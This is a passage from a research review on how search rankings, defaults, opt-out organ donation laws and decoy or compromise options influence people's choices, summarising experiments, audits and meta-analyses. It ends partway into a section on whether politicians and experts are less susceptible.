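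Ziems and colleagues found something similar in an independent experiment. Participants rated their agreement with one side of a debate, looked at a ranked list of articles, then rated their agreement again. The bias of the ranking predicted the change in their opinions only among those who clicked on at least one result. Participants chose whether to click, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide. But it suggests that seeing a biased list of links has little effect unless people read the linked articles.

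Search engines sometimes let people read an answer without clicking, in a box above the ordinary results with text taken from one page. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) studied these boxes in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* and found that people tended to adopt the view in the box and even its way of weighing the question. This is another effect of making one source prominent, but the box also supplies an argument.

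The search experiments are therefore a poor guide to what order does when people read everything. For readers who stopped early, putting a page on the fifth screen was nearly the same as leaving it out. An adviser who lists two treatments in a short paragraph has much less power to hide information through order than one who gives a patient thirty articles, because the patient will probably read about both treatments.

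### What real rankings look like

The experiments show what a very lopsided ranking can do, but not whether search engines produce one. Researchers check this with audits, in which they run many searches and classify the results. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent automated browsers to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo before the 2024 European Parliament and American presidential elections. They used neutral queries, such as "Who should I vote for", and collected about 4,360 first pages of results.

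In Europe, the results mentioned far-right parties and politicians more often than their polling, past votes or news coverage would predict. In the United States, all four engines mentioned the two parties about equally often, with a slight tilt towards Republicans. When the researchers asked about the most important issues, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% when the economy was left out. The other engines leaned slightly towards issues that mattered more to Democrats.

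Many of the pages that mentioned the far right were news stories, so a mention did not imply endorsement. In *Bias or Balance?*, Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026) instead examined the position each page took. They turned 38 political statements from a German voting guide into queries for Google and Bing before the same European election, and students judged whether each page supported the statement, opposed it or was neutral. About half the pages were neutral. For each statement, the researchers compared the position of most of an engine's results with the parties' own answers. Left-leaning parties generally matched the results more closely than right-wing ones. The Greens' positions matched Google's results 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the far-right AfD. On Bing, the figures were 57% and 45%.

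Both audits can be right, because search engines could mention the far right often while linking to pages whose positions are closer to those of left-leaning parties. Neither audit is a very reliable measure of political bias. The German students often disagreed about what position a page took, and the wording of the statements may have influenced which pages came up. The European audit has no agreed standard to compare against for how often a neutral search engine should mention each party.

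Real results were also much less partisan than those in the experiments, where at least five of the six results on the first screen favoured one candidate. In the audit by Damião and colleagues, the share of results that even named a party, politician or political group in the headline or web address ranged from 7% on Bing in Europe to 59% on Google in the United States. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a 19-point shift from the laboratory to an ordinary search. Neither audit measured whether the results changed anyone's vote.

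Chance also affects which results people see. Shortly before the main round of the 2020 American primaries, Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021), in *The Matter of Chance*, ran 200 identical automated browsers on six search engines. The browsers entered the same queries at the same time from the same region, with their history cleared between searches, but those using the same engine often got different results. A single search can therefore look biased by chance, so an auditor has to repeat it many times to find out whether the engine consistently favours one side.

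## How strong are defaults, and why do people keep them?

A search ranking changes opinions mainly by changing what people read, but a default can affect even people who have read everything, because it decides what happens to anyone who does nothing. Under an opt-in rule, people have to act to get something, such as a workplace pension or a place on the organ donor register. Under an opt-out rule, they get it unless they refuse. People can choose either option under both rules.

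### Pensions, car insurance and organ donors

The best-known evidence comes from the 401(k), an American retirement account that employers run and often pay into. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that had started enrolling new employees automatically instead of waiting for them to join. Participation among new hires rose by 37 percentage points. Many also kept the preset contribution rate and investment fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. The default therefore also influenced how much they saved and where they invested it.

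New Jersey and Pennsylvania once set opposite defaults for car insurance. New Jersey drivers got a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue after an accident, unless they paid more for the full right. Pennsylvania drivers got the full right, unless they gave it up for a lower premium. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1993 comparison of what the drivers chose.

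In the most famous example, from 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) reports the original results, then tests them again.

| Choice | Share choosing it when they had to opt in | Share when it was the default | Difference |
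|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the 401(k) plan | 49% | 86% | 37 points |
| Full right to sue | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Becoming an organ donor (imaginary) | 42% | 82% | 40 points |

Only the organ donor study assigned people to a default at random. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, and the 401(k) figures compare people hired at different times. But more recent research on savings found effects at least as large. In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested accounts that British employees could fund from their wages. In one experiment, participation after nine months was 48 percentage points higher with automatic enrolment than when employees had to opt in. At an employer that switched to automatic enrolment for new hires, the gap was also 48 points after 18 months in the job.

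Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries, and found that the share of people who counted as donors was mostly in the high nineties under an opt-out rule and far lower under an opt-in rule. The opt-out figures include everyone who has not registered an objection, even those who have never thought about it. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, points out that people often misread this comparison. The psychologist Dan Ariely, for example, described it as showing who was willing to donate.

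### Savings after people change jobs

Joining a pension plan adds to retirement savings only if the money stays there. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) follows new employees at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both. Automatic escalation raises an employee's contribution rate over time unless the employee opts out. The paper compares 62,430 people hired in the year after a change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

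For each employee, the researchers calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same balance by the end of the job, after subtracting withdrawals and any employer contributions lost by leaving early. For example, someone who saves 6% of their pay for two years and withdraws half of it on leaving has an equivalent rate of about 3%.

Counting only first-year contributions and assuming that 85% of employees accepted escalation would have made the new defaults appear to raise saving by 2.6% of income ($1,300 a year on a $50,000 salary). The full calculation gave 0.6% ($300 a year). Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income at four firms, escalation added 0.2% at two firms that already had automatic enrolment, and introducing both together added 0.8% at the other three.

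Part of the early gain disappears because people who have to opt in gradually do so. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports that participation among employees hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25% after one month to 80% after 20 months. Choi and colleagues also cite a study of 46 plans in which automatic enrolment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year among workers who stayed with their employer.

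Many employees also reject automatic contribution increases. In 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The earlier estimate of 85% came from a study that mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due, without checking whether their contributions then rose.

Employees often change jobs, and they withdraw 42% of their balances when they leave. The share withdrawn was 9 percentage points higher among employees hired under the new defaults, because more of them had small balances, which people are more likely to cash out. Many employees also leave too early to keep all of their employer's contributions.

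Nine firms are a small sample, and customers of Vanguard, a large pension provider, accepted escalation at a higher rate, about 60%. But when Choi and colleagues assumed that rate, the estimated gain at the five firms with escalation rose by only 0.4% of income. The estimate also assumes that people behave the same way in each new job and that each new employer has the same kind of plan. The default is still very good at getting people to join, but joining is a poor measure of how much they will have when they retire.

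### Transplants under opt-out laws

Even more has to happen between a donor default and a transplant. The person has to die in circumstances that allow donation, a hospital has to be able to recover the organs, and in many countries the family can refuse. Chan, Gupta and Xu note in *Opt In?* (2026) that opt-in and opt-out countries differ much less in actual donations than in the number of people who count as donors.

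Comparing a country's organ donation rates before and after it adopts an opt-out law is more informative than comparing different countries. Dallacker and colleagues (2024) did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, and found no increase in donation rates, according to a press release on the German science news service idw. The Medical Republic's *Opt-out organ donation isn't enough to boost supply* reports that donations fell by 2.6% and did not start growing faster after the change. The study covered only five countries because more than 30 others lacked reliable data.

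*Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* reaches a more favourable conclusion about two of the same countries, Argentina and Wales. It compares each with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of countries that did not change their laws, and finds substantially higher donation rates in both. The studies may disagree because they use different comparisons. If donations would otherwise have fallen, a law that kept them steady would appear to have no effect in a simple before-and-after comparison.

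An opt-out law might also affect donations from living people, such as kidney donors. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults* found no statistically significant rise in donations after death. According to SUFE's *The downsides of the opt-out solution for organ donations* (2025), the study covered 25 years and 24 countries, six of which switched to opt-out. Donations after death rose by about 7%, while living donations fell by 29%. Because only six countries switched, the estimated fall in living donations could easily reflect other changes, including the pandemic.

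The effect of England's opt-out law is hard to isolate. England introduced the rule in May 2020, and *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* finds that donor numbers there dropped sharply during the pandemic and had not fully recovered. Families also still have an important role. Relatives are no longer supposed to make the decision, but doctors need their help with the dead person's medical history (McLaughlin and Mays, 2024, *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*). *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* reports that consent rates in England have not risen since the change. Spain has a similar law but had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022, which is one of several reasons to doubt that the default explains the differences between countries.

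Chan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the mixed results. In their data from many countries, opt-out laws were associated with more organ donations only when governments enforced them strictly and limited the family's power to refuse. Weaker laws made little difference or were associated with fewer donations. In their model, registration is a signal, so signing up gives the family clear evidence of a person's wishes, while not opting out gives very little. An opt-in rule may therefore produce more donations if the family can refuse. In a large laboratory experiment, opt-in did at least as well as opt-out unless signalling was costly and the family had hardly any power to refuse.

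Even a more favourable review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), describes presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends investing in the hospital services that recover organs. A default has the most effect on the decision it settles directly, and less when other people, or the same person later, can undo the result.

### The average effect

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that each compared an opt-out default with an opt-in default. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 results that involved a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

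These figures measure the difference between two opposite defaults, so an adviser who currently sets no default would usually gain less by adding one. The results also varied a lot around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive and ten were not significant. The other two were significantly negative, which means people chose the option less often when it was the default.

Selective publication does not seem to explain the average. Jachimowicz and colleagues used a method that fills in apparently missing studies based on gaps in the spread of results. It added eight studies, all with larger effects, and raised the average to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not write up yet another result that everyone expects. But such methods are unreliable when effects vary this much, so the correction is weak evidence that the true average is higher.

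Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because people have weaker preferences about products, but did not test that explanation. Results from field experiments did not clearly differ from those in laboratories.

### Effort, advice and ownership

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they take it as a recommendation, or because they already think of it as theirs. All three often apply at once. For example, an employee who stays in a pension plan may dislike forms, trust the employer's judgement and feel that leaving means giving something up.

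Researchers can test whether defaults need effort to work by making them very easy to change. In the organ donor experiment, people could change their status with one click, yet the default still made a difference of 40 points. Physical effort can't explain much of that difference, although thinking about one's own death may take a different kind of effort.

Effort may matter much more outside the laboratory. Choi and colleagues describe a model of pension saving in which joining, leaving or changing the contribution rate costs the employee the equivalent of $250. Together with job changes and the rules on employer contributions, that cost is enough to explain why new employees are slow to join and why those enrolled automatically stay, without assuming that employees take the default as advice. But $250 is a lot for filling in a form, so the figure may also include procrastination or other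 reasons for keeping the default.

Researchers can test whether people treat a default as a recommendation by looking at who set it and whether people trust them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had chosen them. Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees took the company's default as investment advice. Following a default for this reason can be sensible, as with the patient who hears "I will book the surgeon". But if the doctor chose that default to fill an empty slot, the patient wrongly infers a medical recommendation, even though the doctor's statement was true.

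The third explanation is loss aversion. Suppose that surgery is better than radiation by 10 units on one feature and worse by 6 on another. With no default, a patient who weighs the two features equally chooses surgery. If radiation is the default, switching to surgery means gaining 10 and losing 6. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, so the loss counts as 13.5 and the patient stays with radiation. If surgery is the default, switching to radiation is even less attractive, so the patient stays with surgery.

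Researchers can separate ownership from effort by describing one option as the existing situation without making the others harder to choose. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel in which an arbitrary "status quo" label made a policy more attractive. This design does not rule out implied advice, because people may still infer from the label that somebody once had a good reason for choosing the policy. Dinner and colleagues measured how long people took to decide, which provides evidence about effort, and what they thought about while deciding, which can show whether people judge the alternatives by comparing them with the default.

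Few of the studies in the meta-analysis had measured why people kept the default, so Jachimowicz and colleagues asked two trained coders to rate how strongly each default was likely to involve each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to imply a recommendation or to represent the status quo. The ease of keeping the default made no detectable difference.

This is only modest support for the first two mechanisms and weak evidence against effort. The coders agreed only moderately in their ratings of recommendation and ease, and the result for the status quo was no longer significant in a stricter analysis. The studies also rarely varied how hard it was to opt out, although this varies in real policies. Chile, for example, once let people refuse to be donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. A default that takes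 a trip to a notary to change is likely to be stronger than one that takes a click, and it is further from the usual idea of a nudge.

### Repeating the classic experiments

Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the organ donor experiment as part of a preregistered study with 1,920 American online participants. Under the opt-out default, 73.5% chose to be donors, compared with 62.5% under the opt-in default. The default still had an effect, but the gap was 11 points, compared with 40 in the original. The odds ratio fell from 5.93 to 1.67, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, so the original study's small size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Most of the change came from the opt-in group, where far more people agreed to be donors than in the original.

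Another group had no default and had to choose, and 69.7% chose to be donors. The share was only about 4 points higher when donation was the default, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling some participants that their decision would last only three years made no significant difference.

The same participants took part in a repeat of a 2002 experiment on whether people wanted to hear about future health surveys. The default had no detectable effect, with 60.5% agreeing when they had to opt out and 61.1% when they had to opt in. The wording mattered far more. When the statement was "Notify me about more health surveys", 91.7% agreed to hear about them, compared with 28.9% when it was "Do NOT notify me".

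That 63-point gap probably does not show what people wanted. In another test, about receiving information on organ donation, the negative wording led more people to agree to receive it (64.6% against 24.9%). In both tests, most people gave the same answer whether or not the statement included "NOT" (yes for surveys, no for donation information), so many may have overlooked the word. The participants also earned money from online surveys, so they had a strong reason to want more of them. In the donation test, where they had less at stake, the default did make a difference of about 13 points.

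Xiao and colleagues repeated parts of a 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who introduced the term "status quo bias" for people's tendency to stick with an existing option. In one scenario, participants divided a budget between making cars safer and making highways safer. Some participants saw all four possible divisions presented as new proposals, while others saw one presented as the current budget. Participants had to answer questions about the scenario correctly before they could choose.

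In two rounds with just over 300 people each, people were significantly more likely to choose each division of the budget when it was the current one than when another was. The smallest odds ratio was 2.47, which would raise an option's share from 25% to about 45%. Xiao and colleagues also found support for status quo bias in choices between investments and between jobs, although not every comparison was significant.

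They found little or no bias in a fourth scenario, about the colour of a new car. Participants imagined that the dealer had first offered only one colour and then made others available. The bias may have been weak because changing colour cost nothing and involved no uncertainty, because most people know which colours they like, or because nobody had freely chosen the original colour. The researchers did not test these explanations separately, but the result fits the general pattern that defaults have less influence when people already know what they want.

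### The dispute over nudges

Defaults have also been central to a wider argument about nudges. In early 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications, including studies of defaults, reminders and food portions. Maier and colleagues reanalysed this collection.

Maier and colleagues' correction, which cut the average from d = 0.43 to 0.04, was one of three responses published that July. Szászi and colleagues used a different correction and got an average of about zero. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that in several areas the number of effects dropped abruptly at or just below zero, as would happen if researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished. A few very large effects also pulled up the average, leaving 63% of the effects below it.

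In November, Data Colada objected to both the original average and the corrections. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) looked at the largest and smallest effects for two types of study. The largest effect of a reminder came from text messages telling teenagers to go to bed. The messages had no significant effect on the 46 participants as a whole, but the meta-analysis included only the significant result for 20 white participants. For food choices, the extremes were a restaurant menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately (d = −0.24) and a cafeteria that served larger portions of pasta (d = 3.08). Their average, 1.42, does not help predict the effect of either a new menu or larger portions. Barbara Rolls, who ran the pasta study, replied that it had not involved a nudge.

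The objection is especially strong for defaults. Maier and colleagues had estimated that nudges in finance have an average effect of zero and that their effects do not vary. Joe and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this would mean the default for car insurance has no effect. They also suggest that researchers may not publish studies of defaults because the effects seem too obvious, which would bias the average downwards. Their confidence in well-known effects needs some qualification, because one of their main examples is organ donation, where the replication found an effect about a quarter of the original size.

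Maier replied that meta-analysis can handle effects that vary. Joe and colleagues answered with three structures, one two storeys high, one two metres high and one twice the height of Taylor Swift. The heights average "2" with no variation, but that average is meaningless because the units differ.

Replication Index's 2026 reanalysis argues that the corrected averages hide how widely effects vary. Maier and colleagues' model implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so many are well above zero, and the positive ones average 0.26. A separate method, which does not assume that effects follow a bell curve, estimates the average positive effect at 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60). It also predicts that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

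The figure of 0.26 is weak evidence about what a typical nudge will do. Any bell curve with that spread and an average close to zero has a positive half averaging about 0.25, even if half of all nudges backfire. The variation is still important for an adviser who can test many presentations and keep only the ones that work.

The government trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected avoid much of this dispute because they include the unpublished results. Their average gain was 1.4 points, against 8.7 in journals. When DellaVigna and Linos corrected the journal results for selective publication, the journal average fell to 3.2 points. Most of the government trials changed letters or emails, such as by simplifying them or adding a reminder. Forecasters expected a median gain of 4 points in these trials, while people who worked on nudges for a living expected 1.95.

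DellaVigna and Linos's main analysis leaves out changes of default, so it can't show that defaults are weak. The nudge units had run only one such trial, partly because government agencies seldom let them change a default. DellaVigna and Linos give this as one reason why 1.4 points is probably a lower bound on what behavioural science can achieve. The figure is a better guide to what an adviser can gain by rewriting a letter than to the effect of booking the appointment in advance.

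## Can adding an option that few people pick change which one wins?

Defaults have the most effect on people who do nothing. An adviser can also influence people who compare every option carefully, because the adviser decides which options they compare. In Salant and Rubinstein's model, that decision changes the set of options but not the frame.

Suppose a buyer is choosing between laptops A and B, and the adviser could add D or E to the list.

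| Laptop | Price | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| A | £600 | 60 |
| B | £900 | 80 |
| D | £950 | 75 |
| E | £1,400 | 90 |

D costs more than B and is worse, so hardly anyone would buy it. D also costs more than A but is better, so it is not clearly worse than A. The decoy effect, or attraction effect, is a rise in B's share when D is added to the list. Researchers call B the target, A the competitor and D the decoy. E, unlike D, might well appeal to a buyer with enough money. The compromise effect is a rise in B's share when E is added to the list and makes B the middle option.

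### The two rules that these effects break

Theories of rational choice usually include a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the ratio between the shares of A and B to stay the same when another option, X, joins the list:

P(B from A, B) / P(A from A, B) = P(B from A, B, X) / P(A from A, B, X)

A weaker rule, regularity, requires only that no option gains from a new rival:

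P(B from A, B, X) ≤ P(B from A, B)

If independence holds, the newcomer takes the same fraction of buyers from every existing option, so none of their shares can grow. Anything that breaks regularity therefore breaks independence too, but a newcomer can break independence without breaking regularity if it takes a larger fraction of buyers from one option than from another.

| Options on the list | A | B | Third option |
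|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | |
| A, B and D | 42% | 56% | 2% |
| A, B and E | 35% | 45% | 20% |

Adding D raises B's share from 50% to 56%, which breaks both regularity and independence. Adding E lowers B's share to 45%, which is consistent with regularity. But A, which used to be level with B, falls to 35%, which breaks independence. Many researchers would count both cases as effects of the added option, because they look only at B's share relative to A's.

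### The first experiments

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the decoy effect in 1982, using products such as beer, cars and restaurants, each described by two numbers. Adding a decoy increased the share of the option that was at least as good as the decoy on both numbers and better on at least one. This violated regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one. In 1977, according to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), the psychologist Duncan Luce had called regularity the only rule of its kind that no data had yet violated. The result was also surprising because a new product might be expected to take most of its buyers from the product it resembles.

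In 1989, Itamar Simonson found that options also tend to gain share when they become the compromise between more extreme ones. In his later work with Amos Tversky, people choosing between Minolta cameras at $170 and $240 split evenly. When other people were also offered a third Minolta at $470, 57% took the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The $240 camera's share rose by only 7 percentage points, but it went from being as popular as the $170 camera to more than two and a half times as popular.

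### Why a rejected option helps its neighbour

People may decide by comparing options in pairs. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* sets out a model in which an option scores one point for each rival it beats and nothing for a loss or a tie. If A and B tie, adding a third option, D, can separate them. B beats D, but A and D tie because each is better on one attribute, so B has one point and A has none. The model can also give extra weight to the pairs that people compare most often, so the layout of a list could affect which option wins.

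Another explanation is that a decoy changes how much each attribute matters. D increases the price range from £300 to £350, so the £300 difference between A and B covers 86% of the range instead of all of it, and may seem less important. If so, decoys that widen the range further should work better. Castillo tested decoys that doubled the usual range and found no stronger effect, which is good evidence against this explanation.

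Simonson and Tversky proposed two principles that also cover the compromise effect. The first is trade-off contrast. Going from A to B costs £15 for each extra point of quality, while going from B to E costs £50, so B looks like good value beside E. The second is extremeness aversion, in which disadvantages weigh more than equal advantages. A is 30 points worse than E, and E costs £800 more than A. B's disadvantages are smaller, because it costs only £300 more than A and is only 10 points worse than E.

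Simonson proposed in 1989 that both effects occur because people choose what they can most easily justify. They can say that an option beats another on both counts, or that it's in the middle. Both effects tended to be stronger among participants who expected to justify their choices to others. If he is right, clients who have to explain a decision to a spouse or a boss may be easier to steer.

### Numbers, photographs and films

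In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the decoy effect rarely occurs unless numbers describe the options. They ran 38 studies, some of which offered the same choice with an attribute presented either as a number or visually. People chose between gambles that differed in the chance of winning and the prize, or between televisions that differed in price and picture quality.

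| Choice | How the attribute appeared | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Number | 33% | 57% |
| | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The fall in the last row was not quite statistically significant, and a larger repeat found no effect in either direction with photographs. Across all the studies, the decoy effect was significant in four of the five tests that used only numbers, and in none of the 27 in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge an attribute for themselves. In one of those 27, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Adding a watery grape version cut the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, but this fall was also just short of significance.

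Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce a popular example about magazine subscriptions. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan had reported that, among 59 MBA students, the share choosing a print-and-web subscription rose from 43% to 72% when the list also offered print alone at the same price. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 256 picnickers, the share went from 26% to 23%. However, 9% of those who saw the print-only offer chose it, so not everybody regarded it as clearly worse.

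Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people have no strong prior preference between the target and the competitor and notice that the target beats the decoy. It can also fail if people differ widely in which attribute they care about, or if the decoy puts them off. Their criticism is fair for some of the studies, including one that used a mouldy apple as a decoy. But real choices often don't meet these conditions, which limits the effect's practical importance.

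Anna Trendl tested the decoy effect with films, which people usually judge as a whole. In *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics* (2019), she explains that she used a computer analysis of text to identify similar films and also collected participants' ratings. Two experiments found no effect. Trendl published the work with Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett in 2021. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* describes their result as precisely zero, even though the study met all of Huber and colleagues' conditions.

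That paper proposes one more condition, that the decoy must lose to the target but not to the competitor. Suppose people must pick the largest rectangle. The target is 10 wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy beats the competitor on width, so its dimensions make it look like a proper decoy. But the areas are 50, 50 and 40, so the decoy loses to both when people judge by area. In the pairwise model, the target and the competitor each get a point for beating the decoy, so adding it changes nothing. The same could be true of films, because a film that is less appealing than the target is also less appealing than an equally good competitor.

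Earlier experiments had found that arranging three rectangles in a triangle could reverse the effect, so that the decoy hurt the target. For the 2025 paper, the researchers designed star shapes for which the decoy reliably lost more clearly to the target than to the competitor. With these shapes, the usual effect appeared even in a triangle. When they arranged rectangles the same way, they found no overall effect. Both results make it less likely that the triangular layout itself causes the reversal.

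Numbers do not seem to be essential either. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed 1,493 people photographs of olive oil bottles. Larger bottles cost more, and the decoy was a partly filled bottle at the same price as a full one of its size. A large decoy raised the large bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and a small decoy raised the small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. When the pictures differed in qualities such as colour, which people cannot rank by amount, decoys reduced the share of the option they resembled. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people may group similar-looking products, so that a poor one makes the others look worse.

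Frederick and colleagues were therefore right that many realistic choices show no decoy effect, but they defined the conditions for it slightly too narrowly. The effect seems to depend on people being able to see that one option has more of something desirable than another. This is easy to see when the options are described in numbers, or when one of two bottles is half empty.

### The registered report

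By 2025, researchers had blamed the conflicting results on pictures, the order of the options and the layout of the table. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, varied all three in one experiment after registering their plans. Most of their 2,293 online participants made 12 choices among three versions of a product, such as an apartment with scores for size and location. They saw the scores as numbers or bar charts, with the products in rows or columns and in one of six orders, which made 24 combinations.

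The decoy effect was significant in 23 of the 24. On average, the target got about 60% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. Each product was the target half the time, so with no effect its share would have averaged 50%. Replacing a decoy that favours one product with one that favours the other therefore shifted their relative shares by about 20 percentage points.

| Presentation | Target's share of choices between target and competitor |
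|---|---|
| Numbers | 62.3% |
| Bar charts | 58.2% |
| Decoy first, then target, then competitor | 66.1% |
| Target first, then competitor, then decoy | 56.1% |
| Products in rows | 60.3% |
| Products in columns | 60.2% |

The effect was weakest when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy, perhaps because people are less likely to compare options that are further apart. Order mattered even more in *Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction Effect*, a study of how people judge simple stimuli, where some orders produced a decoy effect and others reversed it. Hasan and colleagues' results suggest that a reversal is unlikely in an ordinary product table, whatever its order.

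The experiment is weaker evidence about shopping, because the choices were hypothetical and even the bar charts represented numerical scores. The effect was also weaker for the three products with newly invented scores (57.7%) than for the two that Hasan and colleagues had borrowed from an earlier study because they worked well there.

### Gaining on a rival without gaining buyers

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, tested whether adding an option changes the target's relative share, its absolute share or both. Relative share is how often people choose the target compared with the competitor, and absolute share is the proportion of all participants who choose the target. The decoy and compromise effects were robust for relative share but weak for absolute share.

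On average, the evidence against independence is therefore much stronger than the evidence against regularity. Some experiments clearly violate regularity, including ones by Frederick and colleagues that used numbers, where the target's own share rose by 14 to 24 points. But in the typical study, the third option seems to lower the competitor's share more than it raises the target's.

An adviser who wants B to beat A only needs B's share to rise relative to A's, but one who is paid for each sale of B needs its absolute share to rise. The steering range defined earlier also depends on absolute shares. According to the meta-analysis, nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in one particular way, and leading theories disagree about what would happen with other arrangements.

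Decoys also have most influence over people who hardly mind which option they get. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) pointed out that experiments had shown the effect only where people were close to indifferent, which is where it matters least. An individual buyer loses little by taking the other laptop, but the combined effect can still matter to A's manufacturer, or to anyone else who cares how many people choose each option.

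### Longer lists and real purchases

Most experiments offer three options, but shops and websites usually offer more. *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces* (Marini and Paglieri, 2025) reports two experiments with larger sets, in which the decoy effect remained significant. Two decoys worked better than one, but adding more weakened the effect. Compromise options also weakened it, and decoys could not increase the appeal of an option that was already in the middle.

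Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They identified 20 pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other rated higher on a wine app. For each purchase, they inferred which other wines were available from what customers bought in the same shop that day, which gave lists of 5 to 20 wines. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the others, its share against its rival rose by roughly one percentage point. The effect was close to zero among people who bought wine often.

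One point is far less than the 20 in the registered report. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because the average of a shelf of wines is a much vaguer decoy than a single inferior laptop, and shoppers may never have looked at the ratings. Nobody assigned wines to shops at random, so local tastes could also explain part of the difference. Devine and colleagues also cite a large field experiment on a flight comparison site, in which Rafai and colleagues found no decoy effect among recommended flights.

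*Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 such effects in leading marketing journals to see how closely the tests resembled real purchases. Participants paid for what they chose in only 6% of the tests of the decoy effect and 13% of those of the compromise effect. Only seven of the 460 tests took place in a real shop, restaurant or similar setting. Lang still concludes that these two effects have the most solid support of the 15. However, the review mainly records whether at least one realistic test was significant, which is an easy standard to meet for effects that researchers have tested more than a hundred times each.

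One study that Lang cites found a larger decoy effect when people had to pay than when their choices were hypothetical. Two others found a smaller compromise effect with real payment, and a fourth found no clear difference. Hypothetical experiments may therefore exaggerate what an adviser can achieve by adding an extreme option.

### Choosing the third option

The evidence for the decoy effect is strongest when a short table compares a few options by price and score, with the decoy next to the target. Advisers often use such tables because they are clear, and clients often ask for them. An adviser who describes the same options in conversation, or lets the client try them, has much less reason to expect a decoy to work.

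An honest adviser would also struggle to explain why D was on the list. The adviser can easily justify including the extreme option that produces the compromise effect, because some people want it. Suppose the shop also sells a laptop for £400 with a quality score of 45. Listing the laptops at £600, £900 and £1,400 puts B in the middle, while listing those at £400, £600 and £900 puts A there. Each list leaves out a laptop that somebody might want, but that is unavoidable if the list has to be short.

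An adviser could fairly call either list "three reasonable options". Even an adviser who promises to show "all reasonable options" must decide whether £1,400 is a reasonable price or 45 a reasonable score, and a client who sees only the finished list cannot tell which laptops were nearly included.

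## Are experts and officials less susceptible?

Most participants in these experiments were students, online workers or ordinary voters with no special knowledge of the problem. Experts and officials might be harder to steer. They know the subject, so they should see at once that 96% surviving and 4% dying are the same result. They have made similar decisions many times, so they may have settled views. They often have to explain their decisions to a boss, a court or the public, which could make them more careful.

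Experts may not be less susceptible to framing, since the wording of risks influenced doctors in both the lung cancer study and the Geneva survey.

### Politicians and managers

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave several decision problems to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to citizens online. One was the disease problem, which 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens answered. The table gives the estimated share who chose the gamble.

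| Group | Gain frame | Loss frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
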